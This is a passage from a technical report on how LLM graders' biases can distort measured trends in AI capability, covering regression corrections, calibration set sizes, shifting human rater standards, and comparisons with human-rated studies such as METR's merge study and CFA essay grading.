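where "grader" is 1 for the automated grader and 0 for a person. The coefficient b₁ is the grader's severity at date zero, b₂ is the human trend, and b₃ is the bias trend. The regression then converts the hidden score into a probability for each point on the rubric. It can also include terms for tasks and individual raters, which help when some raters are harsher than others.

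*LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the framework, lists pass/fail verdicts, ratings and counts of mistakes among the outcomes the framework can handle. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each coefficient and updates that range with the data. With only a few models, the starting range for b₃ can noticeably affect the result, and researchers should choose it before they see the ratings.

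The last term allows the grader's bias for each model to differ a little from what the model's release date predicts. Without it, the regression would treat 20 answers from one model as 20 independent pieces of evidence about newer models in general, and the interval on the bias trend would be too narrow.

The regression also pulls noisy estimates toward the line. Suppose the differences between human and grader scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across answers from one model, and the models' biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around the line. If four answers from one model suggest a bias 1 point above the line, the best estimate is only about 0.14 points above it. With 20 answers, it would be about 0.44 points above.

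Dubois and colleagues illustrate their framework with simulated scores, and none of their examples has a release-date term, so this extension still needs testing on real ratings. The coefficient b₃ also combines drift with compression or stretching, so it can change if progress speeds up or slows down.

### How many ratings are enough

Using the same two standard deviations, we can work out how precisely a calibration set measures the bias trend. If people rate n answers from each model,

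standard error = √[(0.3² + 1.5²/n) / Σ (t − mean t)²]

The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by this standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution, with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are models. The multiplier is large for small panels because researchers must estimate the scatter around the line from very few models. The table assumes models spaced evenly over two years and one human rating per answer.

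| Models | Answers per model | Total ratings | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.285 | 3.18 | ±0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.278 | 2.31 | ±0.64 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.269 | 2.07 | ±0.56 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.212 | 3.18 | ±0.68 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 0.150 | 2.07 | ±0.31 |

Spreading 100 ratings over 25 models instead of five narrows the interval by almost 40%. Most of the gain comes from the smaller multiplier, since the standard errors are nearly the same. Even unlimited ratings of the same five models would give ±0.60, which is wider than the interval from 25 models with four answers each. All of these intervals are wide compared with the fitted rate of 1.0 point a year, which limits what researchers can claim about the exact rate.

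Rating more answers usually improves precision more than having extra people rate the same answers. Suppose ratings within each model have a variance of 2.25 (a standard deviation of 1.5), of which differences between raters account for 1.0. With 25 models and 200 ratings, having two people rate each of four answers per model gives ±0.50, while having one person rate each of eight gives ±0.42. A practical compromise is to have a second person rate only part of the set, which is enough to estimate how well raters agree.

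These intervals describe the grader's general tendency to favor newer or older models, including models that researchers add later. Correcting the line for one fixed panel is easier, because the calibration set measures each model's bias directly and the 0.3 drops out of the formula. Twenty answers from each of five models then give an interval of about ±0.42 points a year, and four from each of 25 models give about ±0.50. The larger panel's interval is slightly wider because fewer of its ratings fall at the ends of the date range. But the five-model result describes only how those five models compare.

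The assumed scatter of 0.3 points is plausible but uncertain. In *EuroExec*, the gaps between grader and expert averages had a standard deviation of 0.28 on the five-point scale, or about 0.6 when converted to a scale from 1 to 10. Most of that variation arose because the grader overrated strong models and underrated weak ones. Fitting a line to remove this pattern leaves about 0.25 points of scatter on the 1-to-10 scale. This estimate comes from six models and one grader, so other studies could find much more or less.

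### How much human work a grader can save

A grader is useful for estimating a model's average score if it lets researchers reach the same precision with fewer human ratings. Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that, when the graded sample is very large, the tuned correction needs 1 − ρ² times as many human ratings as an estimate made without a grader, where ρ is the correlation between human and grader scores for one model's answers. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of human ratings needed by 25%, 0.7 by 49% and 0.9 by 81%.

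Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, whatever method researchers use to correct its errors.

A pass/fail example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 80% of tasks correctly and the grader's verdicts are also right 80% of the time, so the two have the same error rate. The most useful realistic grader with that accuracy never passes a wrong answer and makes mistakes only by failing correct ones. It fails the 20% of answers that are wrong and another 20% that are right, so half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong. If θ is the model's accuracy, the share of human labels still needed is 1/(2θ), which is 62.5% for this model and 53% for a model that is right 95% of the time. This share approaches 50% as θ approaches 1 but never falls below 50%.

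The limit matters most for the newest models, since researchers often have no grader clearly better than those models. A grader with an answer key can be far more accurate than the model it grades, so the limit may not apply to tasks like those in APEX. Researchers will probably save much less than half on critiques and research proposals, where the best graders are barely better than chance on some tests.

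### When people's standards change

All of these corrections treat human scores as the truth, but people can change their standards too. Across 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

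The share rose by 1.90 points a month even among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so new voters joining the site don't explain all of the change. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, when voters chose a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so their ranking of the models stayed stable while their idea of an acceptable answer changed.

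Voters wrote their own questions, so harder questions could explain part of the rise. Adjusting for language, subject and difficulty lowered the rate only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. However, the public data don't include the questions, so the researchers couldn't completely rule out that harder questions contributed.

If people rate each model's answers only when the model comes out, changes in their standards distort the trend. Suppose raters become 0.2 points harsher every year. In the five-model example, the human slope falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while a perfect grader with a fixed standard still gives 1.0. The calibration would then show a bias trend of +0.2, and subtracting it would change the correct rate of 1.0 to 0.8. Rating every answer in a single session avoids this, because the raters apply the same standard to old and new models.

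When a series continues for years, people can rate some of the old answers again in each new session, as a grader rescores an anchor set. The Chatbot Arena study tested a similar correction on 18 models. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly change in standards from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Rating fixed answers should work even better than using fixed models, because the task stays the same too.

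The raters from the first session may not be available for the next one. *EuroExec*'s experts worked part time and could leave at any time. Each expert needed about five hours to evaluate six answers to one question, since the answers averaged 7,500 words. At that pace, adding a seventh model to all 413 questions with two experts per answer would take almost 700 hours of expert time. Arnal and colleagues expect adding models to become steadily less feasible as they lose access to the original experts, and note that another group would produce different numbers.

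At the same pace, having two experts rate each answer in a calibration set of 100 would take about 170 hours, which is more realistic to repeat. If the group of experts changes, the new members should rate a sample of the old answers along with the new ones, so that researchers can estimate how much harsher or more lenient they are. Suppose the difference between the two groups' scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 50 shared answers, the average difference has a standard error of 0.21 points. If the new group takes over at the third of the five models, this adds about 0.13 points a year of uncertainty to the slope fitted to the human ratings.

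## What human ratings can establish: direction and rate

A calibration set of affordable size can show whether quality is rising, because this requires only a rough limit on the grader's error, but it leaves the exact rate of progress uncertain.

### Testing whether a rise is real

The grader's fitted rate is the human rate plus the bias trend, so human-rated quality is rising exactly when the fitted rate exceeds the bias trend. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the human ratings rule out a bias trend large enough to explain the whole rise in the grader's scores.

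Grader C from the earlier comparison gives a fitted rate of 1.4 points a year. If the models had not improved, its bias trend would also have to be 1.4, so over two years it would have to overrate the newest model by 2.8 points more than the oldest, on a ten-point scale. Suppose people rate four answers from each of 25 models, and the estimated bias trend is 0.4, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.96. The whole interval is well below 1.4, so the rise is real. But the human rate could be anything from 0.44 to 1.56 points a year, and the fastest is 3.5 times the slowest.

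This calculation treats the slope of 1.4 as exact. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as in an earlier example, the range widens to roughly 0.4 to 1.6, but the conclusion stays the same. The test also works for a flat line, where a negative bias trend could hide real progress.

Human ratings are still needed, even though the known biases seem too small to explain the rise. In the earlier example, formatting added 0.175 points a year, so it would take eight biases of that size, all favoring newer models, to reach 1.4 points a year. Some biases may also be shrinking. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, although Soumik's padding tests gave a less reassuring result.

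This argument covers only the biases that someone has measured. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes a formal guarantee for measured biases, and warns that the guarantee can mislead if the measurements miss a larger bias. A comparison with human scores reflects the combined effect of all grader biases, including those that nobody has thought of.

### From a rate to a date

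Forecasters often want to know when models will reach some level, such as an average rating of 9. In the five-model example, people rate the newest model 6.0, which leaves a gap of 3 points. The time left is the gap divided by the rate. The table shows how the precision of the calibration set affects this estimate, using the earlier intervals and grader C's estimated human rate of 1.0.

| Calibration set | Human rate (points a year) | Years to gain 3 points |
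|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 100 ratings | 0.09 to 1.91 | 1.6 to more than 30 |
| 5 models, 500 ratings | 0.32 to 1.68 | 1.8 to about 9 |
| 25 models, 100 ratings | 0.44 to 1.56 | 1.9 to 6.8 |
| 25 models, 500 ratings | 0.69 to 1.31 | 2.3 to 4.3 |

All four calibration sets establish that quality is rising. The earliest plausible date differs by less than a year between them, but the latest differs by decades because the time needed grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

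The table also assumes that researchers know exactly how good the newest model is, but a calibration set measures the grader's bias best near the middle of the date range, a year before the newest model. If quality has risen by only 0.44 points a year, the newest model is probably at about 5.4, not 6.0. The remaining 3.6 points would then take about eight years at that rate. Including this uncertainty widens the range for 25 models and 100 ratings from 1.9 to 6.8 years to about 1.6 to 8 years.

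Grader A adds 1.5 points to every score, so its scores give the correct rate but the wrong date for reaching a given score. If we extend the fitted lines beyond the newest model, the human ratings reach 9 after 3.0 years and grader A's scores reach 9 after 1.5 years. In general, a constant error in the scores shifts the date by the error divided by the rate.

The other graders' lines reach 9 after 6.3 years for B, 1.6 years for C and 4.1 years for D. Graders A and C give almost the same wrong date, A because its level is wrong and C because its rate is wrong. Grader D never gives a model an average above 5.5, so its scores will never reach 9, even though its line does. To forecast a date, researchers therefore have to correct both the grader's average bias and its bias trend.

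### What each claim requires

Claims about a graded trend differ in how much has to be true of the grader. The table starts with the least demanding.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One of two distant models is better | The grader's bias differs between them by less than the gap in their scores |
| Quality is rising | The bias trend is smaller than the fitted rate |
| One capability is rising faster than another | The two bias trends differ by less than the two fitted rates do |
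| Progress is speeding up | The bias trend has grown by less than the fitted rate has |
| Quality is rising by 1.0 point a year | Researchers know the bias trend precisely |
| Quality will reach 9 in three years | Researchers know the bias trend and the average bias precisely, and progress continues at the same pace |

People can tell which of two widely separated models is better without a language-model grader. The oldest and newest of the five models are 2 points apart. If people rate 20 answers from each, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the mean ratings has a standard error of 0.47 points, less than a quarter of the gap.

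When researchers compare two trends, any drift in the grader's bias that affects both equally cancels out. For example, if a grader favors newer models by 0.4 points a year on both legal memos and critiques, its scores can still show correctly which is improving faster. But researchers have to check that the drift is equal. With 25 models and 100 ratings for each kind of task, the 95% interval on the difference between the two bias trends is about ±0.77 points a year, which is too wide to tell a fitted rate of 1.4 from one of 1.0.

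A steady drift in the grader's bias also cancels out of an estimate of acceleration, so researchers who assume the drift is steady need no human ratings for that estimate. Checking the assumption takes many ratings. If they split the 25 models into an earlier and a later year, 100 ratings measure the change in the bias trend only to within about ±2.3 points a year, an interval four times as wide as the one for the bias trend itself. The table ranks claims by what must be true of the grader, so a claim higher up can still take more ratings to verify than one below it. Claims of acceleration also depend on the spacing of the rubric's scale, which human ratings on the same rubric cannot correct.

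Estimating the rate precisely takes far more ratings than establishing its direction. For a fixed panel of 25 models, 100 ratings give an interval of about ±0.50 points a year. Narrowing it to ±0.10 takes about 25 times as many ratings, or 2,500. If the claim is about models in general, even unlimited ratings of those 25 models leave an interval of ±0.21.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often defend a grader by reporting how well it agrees with people. The usual measures of agreement mostly support claims about how models rank when they are far apart in capability.

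Percent agreement overstates how well a grader matches people because some agreement happens by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same winner as people in 84.9% of Norman and colleagues' comparisons, but its Cohen's kappa was 0.511. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 graders. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but at the one-in-three chance rate they use, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out.

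A grader can also match many human labels without judging the quality it is supposed to judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders blind to that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

A grader that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench, where people chose the answers they preferred, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Researchers should therefore test a grader on answers from their own study.

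Consistency is even weaker evidence. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest bias toward one position in the pair. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders agreed much more on how comprehensive an answer was than three human annotators did. Yet the graders' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. Some of this low correlation must come from noise in the human scores, since the annotators' agreement on comprehensiveness was close to chance. But all three annotators ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, so even people agreed more on the order than on the scores.

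Rank correlation comes closer to what a trend study needs, but it is only weak evidence about rates. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. A grader scored the work on eight dimensions, such as choosing the right formula and keeping units consistent. A human expert scored 62 items from six models, about ten per model. The human and grader rankings of the six models had a correlation of 0.94, which means they differed only in the order of two adjacent models.

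Zheng, Qiao and Huang conclude that the ranking is stable, while the absolute scores are uncertain by 3 to 5 points out of 100. Their conclusion about the ranking is convincing for models whose scores are far apart. GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 and MiniMax-M2.1 scored 12.9, and no plausible grader bias could reverse a gap of 75 points. But five of the models in the full results, from GLM-5 to GLM-4.7, lie within 4.6 points of one another. Their order could change if the grader's error varies between models by as much as 3 to 5 points, and ten items per model are too few to rule this out.

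Correlations are also higher when the models differ more. Suppose that a grader's bias varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and is unrelated to their quality. The correlation between human and grader averages is then

σ(human) / √(σ(human)² + 0.5²)

If the standard deviation of the models' human averages is 2 points, the correlation is 0.97. If it is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.71, although the grader is no worse. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise notes that a more diverse set of search systems can inflate the correlation even if the grader can't separate the best ones. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the correlation between an older word-matching metric and human judgments was only about 0.08 for the closest 20% of system pairs. A panel that covers several years of rapid progress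 contains very different models, so almost any reasonable grader will have a high correlation on it.

A grader whose scores correlate highly with human ratings can still misorder two systems that people rate far apart. *FindLink* (2026), a study of models that assess connections between scientific findings, compared a grader with three human reviewers, and their average scores for 12 systems had a correlation of 0.958. Yet the reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B 3.48 out of 5 and GLM-4-9B 1.92, while the grader gave them 2.25 and 2.50. In a line fitted to all 12 systems, a one-point difference in human scores corresponds to a difference of about 0.83 points in the grader's scores. If the same relationship held between old and new models, the fitted rate would be about 17% too low.

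### What a forecaster can do with a range

For coding and mathematics, knowing only the direction of a trend is usually of little use to a forecaster, because most people already expect language models to improve and decisions depend on how fast and by when. Direction is more useful for tasks such as judging research proposals or philosophical arguments, where most models still do little better than chance on some tests and evidence of a steady rise would be news.

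Human ratings also narrow down the rate. A range of 0.44 to 1.56 points a year rules out both no improvement and a pace of 2 points a year. The range is most useful to someone preparing for the earliest date at which models could reach a threshold, because even a modest calibration set limits that date fairly well. It is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether models will be good enough by a deadline four years away. The range is consistent with either answer, so the objection is right about this kind of decision.

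Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by limiting how wrong the grader could be. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this for a single model's failure rate in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use a small human-labeled calibration set and a much larger set of answers that only the grader has labeled. They calculate a plausible range for each of the grader's two error rates from the calibration set. They then find the failure rate and error rates that make all the labels most likely, keeping the error rates within their ranges. This prevents a few unusual human labels from producing an absurd correction.

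In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, including the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. Dividing the answers into groups by the grader's confidence raised the reduction to as much as 30%. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so matching these reductions by adding labels would take up to about 10% and 43% more of them. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But if the limits on the error rates are wrong, they introduce a bias. Shen and colleagues analyzed the simpler case of fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values and found that more data did not remove the bias.

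The method gives one best estimate, but the same kind of limits can produce a range for a trend. Suppose human ratings show that a grader passes 85% to 95% of good answers and 10% to 30% of bad ones, and the graded pass rate rises from 34% to 76% in two years. This is the same rise as in the earlier example, where the true pass rate rose by 30 percentage points a year.

If the error rates are the same for every model, the true rise is 42 points divided by a number between 0.55 and 0.85, which works out to 25 to 38 points a year. If the error rates can differ between models within the same limits, the oldest model's true pass rate could be as high as 32% and the newest model's as low as 71%, so the slowest possible rise is 19 points a year. A similar calculation gives 41 for the fastest. The limits therefore establish the direction even if the grader's error rates differ between old and new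 models, and the range of possible rates is narrow enough for many plans.

Researchers who want such a range need a higher confidence level than the 75% Shen and colleagues used. Intervals of 75% work well for a single estimate with a small average error, but two independent ones both contain the true error rates only about 56% of the time. For a 95% chance that both do, each interval needs a confidence level of about 97.5%.

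### When even the direction is uncertain

The reversal test can fail because the panel has too few models. With three models spread over two years and 100 ratings, the interval on the grader's general bias trend is about ±3.6 points a year. The same ratings measure the bias trend among those three models to within about 0.36 points a year. Researchers could therefore show that these three models improved, but not that models in general are improving.

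A slow trend is also hard to confirm. With 25 models and 100 ratings, a true rate of 0.56 points a year has about an even chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about 0.8 points a year. A study that finds no clear rise may just have had too few ratings to detect one.

The choice of grader can matter more than the amount of grading when models are close in quality. In the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers written by nine models. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same winner as the human votes in 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and agreed with the human votes on only seven.

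For 16 of the 23 pairs, Luna did not reliably reproduce the human result at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance. It also rated Anthropic's models much higher than voters did when comparing them with other developers' models. In a trend study, this preference could be mistaken for drift.

A second grader is only a partial safeguard. When Han and Kim required Luna and Haiku to agree, 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion, and seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Without human votes, researchers couldn't have told which two graders to trust.

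The direction becomes uncertain again when new models arrive after the calibration set is complete. Suppose researchers calibrate grader C on 25 models over two years, and a new model comes out a year later. Even if the bias continues along a straight line, the new model's corrected score has an interval of about ±1.3 points, which is more than the 1.0 point of real progress expected in that year. If the new model's writing style is unlike anything in the calibration set, the bias may also depart from that line, and the old ratings cannot show whether it has. Having people rate 20 of the new model's answers would measure the grader's bias for that model to within about 0.7 points, whether or not the old trend continued.

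## Published trends checked against human judgment

Very few published trends include human ratings of every model's work. Two studies do, one of code and one of finance essays, so we can directly compare the slopes fitted to human ratings and to automated scores. Other studies checked the grader on only a handful of answers, on answers not written by models, or only against other graders. Their trends may be right, but much less human evidence supports them.

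### Software tests and maintainers on the same code

METR's March 2026 merge study measured both slopes, although its automated grader was a set of software tests, not a language model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the tests check whether it solves the problem. METR wanted to know how often a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, would merge (accept) a patch that passes.

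Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). They didn't know who or what had written each patch. For the main results, they reviewed only the patches that passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This seems reasonable, because in a smaller check of 27 problems, the tests wrongly failed a valid patch for only one.

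The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. This is the earlier correction for pass/fail grades, applied to the maintainers' decisions with a true-positive rate of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of zero.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than test pass rates (standard error 2.7). They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). By the slope identity, this difference in slopes is the tests' bias trend.

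Without the adjustment, the slope gap is 15.5 points a year. Dividing by 0.68 changes only the maintainers' slope, because the human patches pass all the tests. The two gaps therefore imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and merge rates by about 12.5 before the adjustment, or 18.4 after it. The tests overstated the rate of progress by about half compared with the adjusted merge rates, and by more than a factor of two compared with the unadjusted ones.

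The 68% comes from 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. That range alone would put the slope gap anywhere from 5 to 13 points a year. METR's standard errors don't include this sampling uncertainty.

METR also repeated the comparison for different groups of models and projects. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Average gap (points) | Slope gap (points a year) |
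|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| The same, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Record-setting models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row, but the slope gap ranges from −12.1 to 23.7 points a year. The slope gaps for Sphinx and scikit-learn differ by 33.5 points a year, more than two and a half times the standard error of that difference, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The projects may have different requirements for patches. The result may also depend on individual reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each.

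The row for record-setting models leaves out GPT-5, whose code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models. GPT-5 is the second-newest model in the panel, so its rejected patches lower the recent end of the human trend. Part of the 9.6-point gap may therefore reflect one developer's coding style rather than a general change over time. The standard error in the record-setting row is 12.1, but with these release dates, dropping one model should raise it only from 5.5 to about 6, so this figure needs checking.

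The reasons maintainers reject patches show how the two trends can differ. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many failures shifted from broken code to working code of poor quality. That shift raises test scores but not the merge rate, because maintainers reject both kinds of patch. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly code quality improved, so the trend in merge decisions may partly catch up later.

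Converting the results to time horizons makes the difference in level look even larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The data can't establish a difference in doubling time, because the 95% interval for that difference runs from −158 to +2 months.

METR doesn't claim that the models are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it.

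### Did merge rates rise at all?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about these results, argues that merge rates may not have risen since early 2025. It compares how well a rising line, a single step up and a constant predict each model's merge rate from the other models' rates. The constant had the smallest squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

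These errors are close together. They correspond to typical misses of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, from only five models.

The uneven release dates also make a line do worse on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fits a line to the other four models and extends it back eight months. The resulting prediction error is about six times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's distance from a line fitted to all five.

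Even if merge rates were really rising by 8 points a year, a constant would on average predict them better than a line, given these dates and the noise in the rates. Unadjusted merge rates averaged about 23%, and with about 95 problems per model, chance gives each rate a standard error of roughly 4 points. Differences between models unrelated to their age would let the test miss even larger trends. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence against moderate progress.

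The choice of models is another reason for caution. The panel contains three Sonnet models, one Opus model and GPT-5, so it doesn't follow one product tier throughout. It also ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has no data on the trend after that.

But the post is right that the evidence for a steady rise is thin. By the same rough calculation, the unadjusted human slope of 12.5 points a year has a standard error of about 4, so these five models probably did improve by the maintainers' standards. Most of that evidence comes from the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the four later models, which a single jump before early 2025 would explain about as well as a steady rise.

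### An examiner and GPT-4.1 on the same essays

In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) compared human and language-model grading of the same answers. They gave 23 models mock exams for Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) program, a qualification for investment professionals. The exams included 43 essay questions worth 149 points in total. GPT-4.1 and one certified human grader each graded all 989 essay answers, using a rubric and a reference answer for each question.

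The examiner gave higher marks than GPT-4.1, by an average of 5.6 points out of 100 according to the paper, although the 23 gaps it lists average 5.2. The two graders gave the same mark on about 70% of the answers. Shetty and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was harsher because it was prompted to be strict and because the reference answers were shorter than the models' essays.

GPT-4.1 gave three models higher scores than the examiner did: o4-mini by 3.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2.7 and DeepSeek R1 by 0.7. These exceptions may be due to chance. If the published variances are in exam points, as they seem to be, each model's gap has a standard error of about 5 points out of 100.

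GPT-4.1 didn't favor its own essays. It gave them 14.1 points less than the examiner did, the largest gap in the study.

GPT-4.1 also kept the differences between models close to their size in the examiner's scores. In a line fitted to the 23 pairs of scores, a one-point difference in the examiner's scores corresponds to 1.05 points in GPT-4.1's. DeepSeek, by contrast, greatly widened the gaps between models in *EuroExec*. The reference answers and point-by-point marking probably helped GPT-4.1, as they did in Lin's exam experiment.

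The paper gives no release dates, but *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) lists them for 13 of the 23 models. We used those dates to calculate the two slopes and the bias trend below, which neither paper reports.

| Slope for 13 models | Points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's scores | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1's scores minus the examiner's (bias trend) | −0.4 | 4.2 |

GPT-4.1's slope is the sum of the two, 8.6 points a year. Two of the listed release dates look wrong, since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 rather than May and o3-mini in January rather than April. Correcting them changes the bias trend only slightly, to −0.3.

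The human and automated slopes are close, but this panel could not have detected a moderate difference between them. The 95% interval on the bias trend is about ±9 points a year, as large as the rate. Eleven of the 13 models came out within four months of one another, so the slope depends heavily on the other two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The examiner's scores don't establish a general rise over time either. The panel mixes large models with small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano, so differences in size obscure any trend.

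### Checking the grader on answers from elsewhere

Leelawat and Griffin tested their grader carefully, but not on the answers their trend is based on. Their benchmark adapts a detective board game. A model reads the introduction to a case, chooses which locations to visit, and answers questions about the crime again after each visit. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 to 3. A model earns a higher overall score for correct final answers and for reaching them early.

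To validate the grader, the researchers wrote sample answers and had five people mark them. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as a human marker 87.4% of the time, and two human markers agreed 88.6% of the time. The root-mean-square difference, which gives extra weight to large disagreements, was 0.41 points between GPT-4.1 and a human marker and 0.40 points between two human markers.

That is good agreement, but the researchers probably wrote answers that illustrate each score fairly clearly. A language model's answer may be longer, more confident and wrong in less obvious ways. The sample answers also have no release date, so they can't show whether the grader treats old and new models alike.

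Leelawat and Griffin report that model performance rose from the lower quartile of human players to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. Around half of the rise came from steady improvement across releases, and the rest came from a jump when reasoning models arrived.

Comparing models of the same type gives similar proportions. Among models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o scored 1.10 and GPT-4.1, released about a year later, scored 1.45, a gain of 0.35 points. Among reasoning models, o1 scored 1.66 and GPT-5, released 11 months later, scored 2.10, a gain of 0.44 points. A line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 rises by 1.00 point in 15 months, and more than half of that rise comes from the change in type. Extending that line would mean assuming another jump of the same size.

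The agreement figures limit how much grader bias could change the result. An average error can't be larger than the root-mean-square error, so GPT-4.1's average bias on the sample answers was at most 0.41 points in either direction. Suppose this limit also holds for the models' answers. If the grader scored GPT-4o 0.41 too low and GPT-5 0.41 too high, GPT-5 would still be ahead by 0.18 points. With the opposite errors, it would be ahead by 1.82. The size of the improvement could therefore vary by a factor of ten, and if the grader makes larger errors on the models' answers than on the sample, even the direction is uncertain.

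The comparison with people is less certain than the scores because the human group consisted of only five computer science students. Leelawat and Griffin put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human players (95% interval 86 to 100) and GPT-4.1 at the 53rd (0 to 91). A trend in percentiles is therefore subject to uncertainty from the very small human sample as well as from the grader.

### A large rise with a small human check

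*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend from a cleaner panel. Its benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, with a checklist for each question based on the instructor's solution. Four successive OpenAI models answered every question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers.

| Model | Share of checklist items met | Questions with every item met |
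|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | not stated |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

The GPT-5 figure in the last column is GPT-5.4's result minus the reported gain of 1.1 points. Over roughly two years, the first measure rose by 23.3 points and the second by 34.4, or about 12 and 17 points a year. Both measures use the same answers and grader, so the rate again depends on how the researchers turn the grader's verdicts into a score.

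Three people who had graded in business schools wrote their own checklists and graded answers before they saw the automated results. All three graded the same ten answers, and Patel and colleagues report their agreement statistics for those ten. The automated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. The human graders considered 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or thought it as good as their own.

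Ten answers are enough to detect a badly broken grader but not to measure a trend in its bias. With ten answers, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Splitting them among four models would leave two or three answers per model.

Patel and colleagues also had two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, grade the work of three current models. All three graders ranked the models in the same order, and their average scores correlated at 0.999 or higher. The researchers take this as agreement about how far apart the models are, but a correlation doesn't change if one grader widens every gap by the same factor, so the graders could still disagree about the slope. The test also left out GPT-4 Turbo, whose score affects the slope most.

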